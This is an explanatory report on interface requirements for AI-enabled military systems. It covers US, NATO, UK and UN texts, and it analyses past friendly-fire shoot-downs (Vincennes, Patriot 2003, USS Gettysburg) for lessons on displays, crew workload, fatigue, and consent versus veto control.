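# Human-machine interfaces for AI-enabled military systems: control, workload, fatigue and the prevention of unintended engagements

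## What the requirements say and the terms they use

A human-machine interface is the set of displays, alerts, controls and procedures through which people understand and direct a system. Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to detect objects in sensor data, label them, propose targets and, in some weapons, engage them. In these systems, the interface shows the crew what the software has found and what it is about to do, and lets the crew order it to continue or stop. A crew that misreads the display, or reads it too late, can fire on something it did not intend to hit.

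Several governments have written requirements to prevent unintended engagements. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and rewritten in 2023, bears most directly on interfaces. The United States, NATO and the United Kingdom also have broader principles, and there is a text from United Nations talks in Geneva. Most of these documents are short and leave a great deal to whoever builds the system.

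### An illustrative battery

The terms are easier to explain with an invented example, in which three people run a counter-drone battery that protects a military base. A tracking operator watches the radar and camera picture and maintains the tracks. Each track is a running record of one object's position and speed. A fire-control operator handles the interceptors, and a battery commander authorises their use. An AI classifier, which is software that sits between the sensors and the crew, labels each track as a hostile drone, friendly drone, bird or light aircraft.

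The battery's figures are illustrative and describe no real system. Drones fly straight at the base at 50 metres per second (180 km/h). The system declares a drone 6 km from the base, meaning that it shows the crew the track as a probable hostile. The crew must stop the drone at least 1 km from the base. The drone covers the 5,000 metres in between in 5,000 ÷ 50 = 100 seconds. In that time, the operators must look at the track, the commander must decide whether to engage, and the interceptor must launch and reach the drone.

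### The terms

- An *unintended engagement* is a use of force that damages persons or objects the human operators did not intend to target.
- The *operator* works the system directly. The *commander* authorises its use.
- *Situation awareness* is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.
- *Workload* is the demand a task places on a person relative to that person's capacity.
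- *Fatigue* is a reduced capacity to perform that comes from sleep loss, time awake, time of day or time on task.
- *Governability* is the degree to which people can detect unintended behaviour in a deployed system and disengage or deactivate it.

An engagement can be unintended even if a human approved it. Suppose the classifier labels a light aircraft as a hostile drone, the fire-control operator approves the shot, and it hits the aircraft. Even though every control worked, the engagement is unintended because the operator meant to hit a drone.

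To prevent the engagement, someone in the battery has to notice that the track is flying higher than the drones usually do, recognise that the label is probably wrong, realise that an interceptor will launch in a few seconds, and use a control that stops it. The first three steps are situation awareness, which depends on the information the interface shows. If the screen shows the label but hides the altitude, the crew cannot tell from it that the track is unusually high. The last step depends on the interface having a control that works.

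Workload is the ratio of a task's demands to the operator's capacity to meet them. Monitoring eight tracks instead of one raises the demand. Fatigue lowers the capacity, so the same eight tracks create a heavier workload for a crew at four in the morning than at noon. In both cases, the crew examines each track more briefly or less carefully and is more likely to miss a wrong label. The interface can reduce demand with a good alert that saves the operator a search, or increase it with a false alert that creates more work. Hours of watching an empty screen can also cause fatigue, because they are still time on task.

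Governability therefore depends on both the crew and the equipment. Even with a faultless stop button, a battery may be much less governable at the end of a shift, when the crew is tired, than at the start.

### The interface clause of Directive 3000.09

The clause appears in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known in the field as Directive 3000.09, which covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. In American usage, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, while a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets selected by a human operator. The boundary is disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treated the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. Interface designers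 can mostly ignore this dispute, because the clause applies to both kinds of weapon.

Its purpose is to let operators make informed and appropriate decisions about engaging targets, and it has three parts.

The interface must be *understandable to trained operators*. For example, the department wants it to show clearly which actions the operators have to take and which the system will take by itself. In the illustrative battery, the fire-control operator should always be able to tell whether the launcher is waiting for approval or about to fire. Because the standard is a trained operator, a screen that baffles a visitor can still pass, and judging the screen requires looking at the training too, for which the directive sets separate duties.

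*Transparent feedback on system status* plainly covers the weapon's mode, the health of its sensors and the readiness of its interceptors. The wording leaves open whether it also covers the classifier's grounds for calling a track hostile. A neighbouring paragraph calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can see into, audit and explain, but those personnel may be engineers or investigators rather than an operator with an illustrative 100 seconds available. A specifier who wants the classifier's evidence on the screen should therefore include it in the specification.

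*Clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions.* The word "functions" allows for a crew that switches off automatic engagement but keeps its radar picture. A clear procedure can still take too long, for example if it has six steps across two menus. The clause also leaves open whether deactivation affects an interceptor already in the air.

Another paragraph of the directive has implications for interface design, though it doesn't mention the interface. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what the commander and operator intended. If the weapon cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before continuing. The system may therefore prompt the operator in the middle of an engagement. Designers have to decide when the prompt appears, how much it interrupts the operator and what the weapon does if nobody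 responds. The last of these decisions could determine whether the weapon fires.

The clause also applies to weapons that are exempt from the directive's senior review. Under that review, most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and of three again before fielding. The department exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed installation against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they engage materiel and not people. The illustrative battery would probably qualify for one of these exemptions, but its interface would still have to meet the clause.

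### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) contained a shorter version of the same clause. The department asked for an interface that trained operators could readily understand, and added the example about who does what in 2023. It also asked for "traceable" feedback on system status, which became "transparent" feedback in the later text. The line on activation and deactivation did not change in substance.

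The change from "traceable" to "transparent" may matter. Feedback is traceable, in the ordinary sense of the word, if someone can follow it back to its origin, such as the sensor that produced a warning and the time it did so. It is transparent if the operator can see what is going on. A clear status panel with no history would therefore be transparent but not traceable, and a detailed log that nobody can read during an attack would be only traceable. The department still provided for traceability in 2023, when it added the paragraph on auditable technology and wrote its AI principles, one of which is "traceable", into the directive. But those provisions cover relevant personnel in general, so the operator at the console arguably has a weaker claim to traceable feedback than in 2012.

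Other edits change what a project has to prove. In 2012 the department wanted testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, but by 2023 it wanted "sufficient confidence" that they would. The new phrase more accurately reflects what tests can establish, and somebody must now decide how much confidence is sufficient. The 2012 text limited engagements only by time, whereas the 2023 text adds geography and other operational constraints, so a crew now has reason to want the display to show the boundary of the permitted area along with the clock.

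### The overdue revision

President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), of 5 June 2026, ordered another update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. The Pentagon had released no new version by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, a summary of Washington Post reporting by the news agency IANS. Press coverage up to early December gives no sign of one since. The 2023 text is therefore the one to work from for now, but anyone starting a specification should first check whether it has been replaced.

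The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as one in which a human initiates actions, and it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If AI did initiate actions, interfaces would have to show operators more, because a person monitoring an action they did not start would have to learn from the screen why it began.

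The pressure to approve counter-drone weapons quickly is particularly strong. In a memorandum of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to employ counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction", and to report it to the joint task force that coordinates such weapons. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described the memorandum as an attempt to reform slow approvals for buying and fielding. The memorandum concerns these administrative approvals, not decisions to fire, but if a commander holds a battery back until its crew trials are finished, the delay may still be recorded as a risk.

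### Governability in American, NATO and British policy

The Department of Defense adopted five AI Ethical Principles on 21 February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The 2023 directive reprints them. Under "governable", the Department commits to building AI that does what it is meant to do, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can be disengaged or switched off once fielded if it behaves in unintended ways.

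That wording does not specify who must detect a problem, so software that checks itself and shuts itself down might satisfy it with no human involved. Such software is worth having, but it fails in a case like the light aircraft, where the classifier is wrong and the software does not detect the error. For an interface, the useful sense of governability is the narrower one, in which people detect the problem and stop the system.

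NATO's governability principle comes closer to that sense. Allied defence ministers adopted it in October 2021 as one of six principles in the alliance's first AI strategy. It resembles the American principle in most respects, including its concern for unintended consequences and its mention of disengagement and deactivation, but it also explicitly requires AI applications to allow for appropriate human-machine interaction, which the American principle only implies.

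The United Kingdom has no separate principle called governability. The Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024 as its internal rulebook for AI, and based it on five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Two of these cover most of what governability means. Responsibility requires a team to establish who answers for a system and to define clearly how humans will control it throughout its life. Understanding requires designers to ensure that the relevant people can understand the system and its outputs.

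### The United Nations text

The talks in Geneva take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", as its mandate put it. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting, according to the transcript published by the UN.

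The report's drafters kept a statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what they removed: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to design and development. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and considers the result watered down, but its list is consistent with the Washington Post's account, which IANS relays. According to the Post, American and Russian diplomats also secured the removal of a provision for humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack.

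These losses make it harder to derive an interface from the text. Explainability and traceability translate fairly directly into information that a screen can show or a log can hold. Designing for "control and judgment" would require much more argument about how much control is enough. With design and development removed, the text applies to how people use a weapon, after its display has already been built. The American position seems at odds with the Pentagon's own policy, which includes "reliable" and "traceable" as principles, though a government may accept a standard at home and refuse it as an international commitment.

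The deleted provision on target review would have raised the question of how many targets needed review. The Post has reported that the US military used a chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets in parallel, so this average doesn't measure how long anyone spent on a given target, but it shows why a requirement for "human review" means little unless it also sets a staffing level and a review time.

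Even the phrase that survived can be read as requiring little. In another UN transcript, Turkey's delegate stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not call for constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

It is also unclear which systems the text covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, a draft of December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The final report describes a combination "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as the result, without intervention by a human operating it. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the looser phrase could cover sensors and data systems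 merely because they can feed a targeting cycle, and could subject them to the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. The chair thought the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, a tracking display in a distant operations room might count as part of the illustrative battery. It is also unclear whether the battery itself fits the description, because it shoots at unmanned drones but the same interceptor could bring down a crewed aircraft.

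In November 2026 the convention's member states held a review conference and gave the experts two more years. Their new mandate is to develop an instrument and make recommendations on its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not commit to binding rules. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a text, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

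### What binds whom, and the missing numbers

The directive and JSP 936 have the most force of these texts, and both are orders that a ministry gives to itself. Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's components, but the department can rewrite it. The 2012 version allowed the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review's requirements, including those on the interface, for urgent military need. Only the legal review could not be waived. JSP 936 binds people working in British defence and reaches suppliers through their contracts. The NATO principles are political commitments that each ally carries out in its own way. The UN text is not yet binding on anyone. The law of armed conflict binds the states concerned regardless of what happens to these documents, but it does not cover screen layouts.

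The requirements contain few numerical limits. The American interface clause sets no maximum time for deactivating a function, no maximum number of tracks per operator and no limit on hours at the console. It does not mention workload or fatigue. The NATO principle also contains no figures, and JSP 936 focuses more on who is responsible and what assurance they need than on how quickly a crew must be able to act.

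The Department of Defense began to fill the gap in 2023 by giving its Under Secretary for Research and Engineering the task of overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomy in weapons. The 2012 text does not include this task. The same official oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of these weapons, which ought to include displays and switches. But the thresholds concern how well the autonomy performs, and the directive assigns no similar task for the crew's limits, such as how many tracks one person can follow or how long that person stays alert.

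For the illustrative battery, the specifier therefore has to turn "clear procedures" into a maximum number of seconds between the order to stop and the point at which the launcher can no longer fire, and then show that a tired crew with several tracks on the screen can meet that limit.

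## What past shoot-downs show about displays and crews

Before setting that limit, the specifier needs a list of the ways a crew can come to fire on the wrong target. Engineers compile such a list through a hazard analysis, in which they trace the events that could lead to each kind of harm and decide what would interrupt them. Accident reports are a good place to start because investigators have already compared what the screens showed with what the crew believed. The reports are less useful for estimating how often things go wrong, since a crew that notices a wrong label and holds fire is seldom investigated.

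### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner carrying some 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the findings of Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and comments by two senior officers who reviewed them. The ship's Aegis combat system, which combined a long-range radar with computers and displays, had recorded data that Fogarty's team could check the crew's testimony against.

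The airliner took off while Vincennes was fighting Iranian small boats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information center, the room where the crew tracks and engages targets. The main events, in GMT, were these:

- **06:47.** The radar picks up the airliner 47 nautical miles away. An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders require.
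- **06:50.** The identification supervisor reads a military code on his console and reports a possible F-14 fighter. Another operator tags the track "F-14" on a large shared screen.
- **06:51.** Vincennes tells the regional commander that it intends to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turns away. He agrees, but tells the ship to warn it first. An officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge him.
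- **06:52.** The aircraft passes the 20-mile point and the captain holds fire.
- **06:53:45.** The aircraft is about 15 miles away. Soon afterwards the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer at a console, begins to report that it is descending.
- **06:54:05.** The captain turns the firing key. The first missile leaves 17 seconds later.
- **06:54:43.** The missile hits the airliner 8 miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

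According to the tapes, the airliner climbed all the way and never sent a military code. The military code attributed to it probably came from the way the console worked. Identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sends a radio query, and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The supervisor's console accepted answers only from a chosen distance, which he had to adjust by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, but the console was still set to accept answers from the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft parked there.

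The altitude error is harder to explain. The large screens could not display altitude in real time, so the crew had to read it from small text read-outs on their consoles. The captain did not usually use his read-out and relied on what his team told him. His principal air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it before passing on reports that the aircraft was descending.

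Several people could have stopped the engagement. The captain of Vincennes and his adviser could have done so by glancing at the read-out. The regional commander had no usable data link and couldn't verify the ship's reports. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had judged the aircraft harmless, and some of his crew were shouting that it was a commercial flight. Fogarty's timeline records no message passing this assessment to Vincennes.

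The crew also struggled with the firing controls. When the console prompted the anti-air warfare coordinator to select a weapon, he pressed the wrong button five times before pressing the right one. Another operator pressed the guidance-radar request button more than twenty times while waiting for the coordinator to finish. These errors did not cause the shoot-down, but a crew could just as easily make similar ones when trying to stop an engagement.

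Fogarty found no negligence. His medical advisers thought that the tactical information coordinator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The two reviewers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that report was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft was still flying towards a ship in combat and not responding to its warnings. If he was right, even a perfect altitude display might not have prevented the shoot-down.

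The chairman nevertheless supported changes to the displays. Fogarty had recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens, and a way to make the IFF console follow the selected track. The chairman suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After trying a mock-up, he also wanted vital data on the large screen, so the captain would not have to keep shifting his attention between displays.

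### Two Patriot engagements, 2003

In the Vincennes case, the computer had the correct data but the crew misreported it. During the invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air-defence system relied on incorrect data from their computers.

On 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men aboard. As the aircraft began its descent, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the crew. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF board of inquiry, which found that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because its flight path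 was changing.

The board traced the wrong symbol to the criteria Patriot's software used to identify anti-radiation missiles. Engineers had based the criteria on the many such missiles available worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado could meet them.

An IFF reply would have prevented the engagement. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of some power failures. The RAF had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed. The battery could send encrypted queries but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it had only a weak connection, by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, to its battalion headquarters, where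 people were most likely to recognise the track as friendly.

US Central Command, which also investigated, blamed the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but it counted the rules among the causes, along with the software criteria, the crew's training and the planned flight routes. The board's broader account is more useful to an interface designer, because blaming only the transponder leads to a repair on the aircraft and no change to the battery's screen.

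On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Much less is publicly known about what this Patriot crew saw. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined both shoot-downs, but its full report is classified. Its public summary indicates that Patriot had labelled one aircraft an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The Tornado was labelled an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 was presumably the one labelled a ballistic missile. A press article reprinted by the AI Incident Database quotes a witness who was in a Patriot command post during the war. He described screens showing ballistic missiles that did not exist or were really American aircraft, and a manufacturer's technician running in to shout "Don't shoot!"

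The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had taught operators to trust the software. It accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. But in the 30 days of the war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With so few missiles among so many friendly sorties, even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly sortie in 1,000 for a missile and recognises every real missile. Over the war it would raise 41,000 ÷ 1,000 = 41 false alarms and 9 true ones. Only 18% of the alarms would be real, so a crew that fired at every alarm would be firing at friendly aircraft about four times in five, even though the software would be right about 99.9% of friendly flights. The specifier therefore needs to ask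 a supplier for the expected number of false alarms in the traffic the crew will face, as well as for the classifier's accuracy.

The board recommended more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted the military to fix the encrypted IFF mode, which had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Identification equipment was also failing in the Red Sea two decades later. The cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi missiles and drones when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18s. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reconstructs the night from the investigation the Navy published a year later.

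For weeks, Link 16, the network ships and fighters use to share tracks, had been dropping out, and the IFF system had been malfunctioning. On the evening of 21 December (GMT), Link 16 failed for about three hours. Commanders then reassigned some jets from strike missions to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. As the jets flew back to the carrier, a new watch took over in the cruiser's combat information center. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know about the IFF fault, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts. Observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had already landed.

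Between 23:25 and 23:26 the Gettysburg fired two missiles. The crew of the first jet watched the launch and thought the ship was aiming at a drone until the missile turned towards them. They ejected before it struck. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire on it.

At 23:25 a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had taken for an anti-ship cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to cease fire, but did not do so for almost five minutes. Other calls to cease fire were either not heard or not acted on, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. An immediate order might have come too late to stop the second missile, since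 the ship fired both within about a minute, but it would have protected any aircraft the crew targeted next.

Investigators concluded that the captain had poor situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed a lack of joint training, cohesion across the strike group and "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates speak up firmly when a senior officer is about to make a mistake. The published accounts do not attribute any part of the error to AI.

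Fatigue may have contributed. Investigators found that "physiological and psychological factors" may have impaired the watch team's understanding, according to Task & Purpose, and Defense-Aerospace describes crews across the strike group working long shifts on limited sleep. Neither report gives the number of hours the people on watch that night had been awake, and the Navy redacted many of the investigation's conclusions. The case is a good reason to test tired crews, but it doesn't provide enough evidence to set a limit on their hours.

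### The causes compared

Many of these events fit under more than one heading. The IFF console on Vincennes, for example, contributed to a wrong classification because nobody could easily see that it was still picking up signals from the airfield. For a hazard analysis, it makes sense to place each event under the heading where a change to the interface or procedure could have interrupted it.

| Cause | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
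|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong classification | Crew tagged an airliner as an F-14 | Software labelled friendly aircraft as missiles | Crew took a friendly jet for a cruise missile |
| Hidden system state | IFF console still listening to the airfield; no altitude on the large screens | No cockpit warning of the Tornado's likely power failure | New watch unaware of the IFF fault |
| Missing identification data | No reply to radio warnings; little current information on airline flights | No IFF reply from the Tornado; one set of codes not loaded | Unreliable Link 16 and IFF |
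| Too little time | Captain aware of the aircraft for 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding | About one minute for the Tornado | Two missiles within about a minute |
| Misplaced trust | Senior officers accepted spoken reports without checking them | Crews trained to trust the software | Crew believed that Link 16 and IFF were working |
| Fatigue | General Crist cited it along with combat and stress | Not among the factors the RAF board listed | Limited sleep across the strike group |
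| Unclear authority | Air-warfare duties split between two officers | Battery operating alone under self-defence rules | Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order |

Misplaced trust contributed to both the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs, but the suggested remedies were opposite. Fogarty thought that the captain of Vincennes might not have fired if he had relied solely on the data in his combat system. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over what the software did. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would have helped in one case and done harm in the other. Both crews would have benefited from seeing the evidence behind the identification where they made the decision. On Vincennes that evidence was the altitude. For the Patriot crew it included the wider air picture, which the battery's own equipment could not supply.

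### From one row to a requirement and a test

The row on hidden system state is a good one to work through, because an interface can correct much of it. Suppose the illustrative counter-drone battery described earlier can query friendly drones for an identification code. The specifier could write:

> *Next to each track's label, the interface shall show one of four identification states: friendly reply; no reply to a query; no query sent; equipment fault or missing codes. It shall show any change of state within 2 seconds. At a change of watch, the outgoing operator shall keep control of the launcher until the incoming operator has acknowledged every open fault.*

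The 2 seconds are illustrative. The four states matter because silence can mean different things. If the equipment works, most friendly drones will answer, so a silent track is more likely to be hostile. If the equipment is broken, friendly and hostile drones are equally silent, so silence doesn't help the crew tell them apart. If the screen shows "unknown" in both situations, the crew may treat an equipment fault as evidence that the drone is hostile.

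Under this requirement, the Gettysburg's display would have shown the new watch the fault. The requirement would have helped the Tornado less, because the battery's encrypted query equipment was working and the screen would have correctly shown that the aircraft had not replied. The screen would also have shown the missing codes, which might have made the battery's crew more cautious, but the failed transponder needed a warning in the cockpit. The RAF's reviewing commander recommended one that would appear in every failure mode.

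To test the requirement, evaluators could disable the query equipment shortly before a change of watch, without telling the crew, and then fly friendly drones towards the base. The crew would pass a run if the new fire-control operator reports the fault within a set time, such as 10 seconds, and nobody approves a shot at a friendly drone. Other runs should use working equipment and hostile drones, so that a crew cannot pass by never firing.

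One successful run is weak evidence of reliability, because crews that fail 10% of the time would still pass any single run 90% of the time. They would pass 29 independent runs in a row only about 4.7% of the time (0.9²⁹), so 29 clean runs would give roughly 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. The runs must be independent, but a crew that has already met the fault will look for it next time, so evaluators would need several crews and a mixture of faults. They would also have to decide whether a 10% failure rate is acceptable when each failure could destroy a friendly aircraft.

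### What changes with machine learning

A supplier could object that these accidents reveal little about a modern system. Patriot in 2003 classified tracks using criteria that engineers had programmed, and people made the decisive misidentification on Vincennes. The battery's AI classifier has instead learned from examples, and it may identify aircraft far more accurately than the 2003 Patriot or the Vincennes crew did.

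Better classification would address only the first row of the table directly. A learned classifier can still depend on a broken IFF receiver. Its operators can still change shift without hearing about a fault, or have a minute to decide and no clear route for a cease-fire order. The classifier could even make an error much like the Patriot software's. The Patriot's engineers used criteria for missiles from all over the world, which didn't fit the threat where the system was deployed, and a developer could likewise train a classifier on drones and aircraft unlike those around the base.

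The objection is stronger when applied to how people understand an error. The RAF board could explain why the Tornado looked like a missile, because its flight profile met the criteria for a missile as it began to descend and it gave no IFF reply. An instructor could turn that into a warning that a crew could remember. With a learned classifier, there may be no such rule to teach. The error may depend on a combination of sensor readings that nobody can describe, so that two tracks that look identical to the operator get different labels. The software may also give a high confidence score to an object unlike anything in its training data. If the developer retrains it, old errors may disappear and new ones appear elsewhere, and what an operator has learned from experience about when to doubt the label may become misleading.

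The difference is one of degree. Some learned classifiers make errors with an obvious pattern, such as confusing birds with small drones at long range, and the false missiles on Patriot's screens in 2003 may have seemed as arbitrary to the crews as a learned classifier's less predictable errors. Still, the specifier should not assume that operators will learn to spot the classifier's mistakes with experience. The interface should show evidence that does not come from the classifier, such as altitude, speed and the camera image, close enough to the label for a quick comparison. The project should also repeat its crew trials after an update that changes how the classifier labels tracks.

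The battery's hazard analysis therefore needs a separate row for errors that follow no rule the crew could learn. These accidents cannot supply the entries, because no inquiry has described a learned classifier being used in them. The entries will have to come from trials in which the classifier makes errors without the crew knowing when to expect them.

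## Assigning decisions and stop authority in the chain of command

Gaps in authority are harder to spot than a symbol missing from a display, because an organisation chart can look complete even when nobody at the consoles is allowed to stop a shot. To find these gaps, the specifier lists every decision that leads to a use of force and assigns each one to a named person or to the machine, a process engineers call function allocation.

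The list of decisions should start before the first track appears. For the illustrative counter-drone battery, someone has to decide during planning which kinds of object it may engage, where and during which hours, and how much the launcher may do by itself. Once a track appears, the crew and the machine have to label it, accept or correct the label, approve a shot, launch, abort the interceptor if it can still turn away, and cease fire. The chain of command also needs to assign someone to decide when the battery may shoot again, because a stop that anyone can cancel gives little protection.

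Each entry should be a decision with at least two possible outcomes. For example, "decide whether this track is a light aircraft" has an answer and a deadline, but "monitor the tracks" is too vague to assign. If a decision is assigned to the machine, the list should also name the person who sets the conditions under which the machine acts.

### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. The framework builds on an older ten-step scale. At step 1 the person does everything. At step 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at step 6 it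 gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. At step 10 the computer acts without regard to the person.

In the illustrative battery, the radar acquires information almost automatically and the classifier does most of the analysis. The commander decides whether to engage, and the fire-control operator launches the interceptor, which then steers itself. Describing the battery stage by stage is more informative than calling it "semi-autonomous", because it shows where a person could catch an error.

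Automation at one stage can also weaken human control at the next. A commander who sees only the label "hostile drone" still chooses whether to fire, but the label largely determines that choice. Parasuraman and colleagues stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. With a classifier installed, the tracking operator stops identifying objects and starts checking the classifier's identifications, which is a different job and may need a different screen.

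The scheme is less reliable for predicting how well a crew will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to comments by the researcher David Kaber, agreed that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They wanted researchers to focus less on constrained, artificial situations and more on the problems that designers of real control rooms face. A level also leaves out much that matters in a weapon. Two launchers could both be at step 6 even if one allows 3 seconds for a veto and the other allows 60. The specifier can use the scheme to describe a design, but needs trials to find out whether the design works.

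### Consent and veto

For a launch decision, the important boundary on the scale is between steps 5 and 6. Under *control by consent*, often called "human in the loop", the system fires only after a person approves. Under *control by veto*, often called "human on the loop", it fires unless a person stops it in time.

Armed forces already use some weapons that need a human decision to fire and others that fire by themselves unless a human stops them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes robotic sentry guns that detect and track a target by themselves, then pass the decision to fire to a human. It also describes systems that protect vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets by themselves, although the operator can switch them off.

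Consent requires the operator to judge a proposal and act on it, while veto requires the operator to keep watching through long periods when most proposals may be correct, recognise a bad one and act before a deadline. Consent is more protective in principle, but it provides no protection if the operator approves everything without looking.

Even a careful operator does not always give informed consent. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems: When and why it breaks down*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios. They examined how time pressure, the display and the type of conflict affected the pilots' ability to make informed decisions about the automation's proposals. A specifier could vary the same factors in a trial of the battery, where the automation would propose firing instead of flight path changes.

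The two arrangements differ most when nobody acts. The table shows what happens if the designers add no special rule.

| Situation | Control by consent | Control by veto |
|---|---|---|
| The operator is silent | The launcher holds fire, and a real drone may get through | The launcher fires, even if the label is wrong |
| The link to the launcher fails | Approval cannot reach the launcher | A veto cannot reach the launcher, which may still fire |
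| The watch changes | An old approval may remain in force after the person who gave it has left | The new crew may not realise that the launcher will fire by itself |

Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier labels 200 tracks as hostile over several months, 180 correctly and 20 wrongly, and that the crew fails to respond in time to 5% of each group. If the system fires only with the crew's consent, these missed responses let 180 × 0.05 = 9 real drones through. If it fires unless the crew vetoes, they result in 20 × 0.05 = 1 unintended engagement. Which is worse depends on what the drones carry and whether the misidentified object is a bird or a crewed aircraft.

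The calculation assumes that the crew is equally likely to miss either kind of track. In a mass attack, the crew will fail to respond more often and most tracks will be hostile, which strengthens the case for veto. The case for consent is stronger on a quiet night with light aircraft nearby. Whoever writes the specification therefore has reason to allow both modes, and must then decide who may switch between them.

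### Lost links and changes of watch

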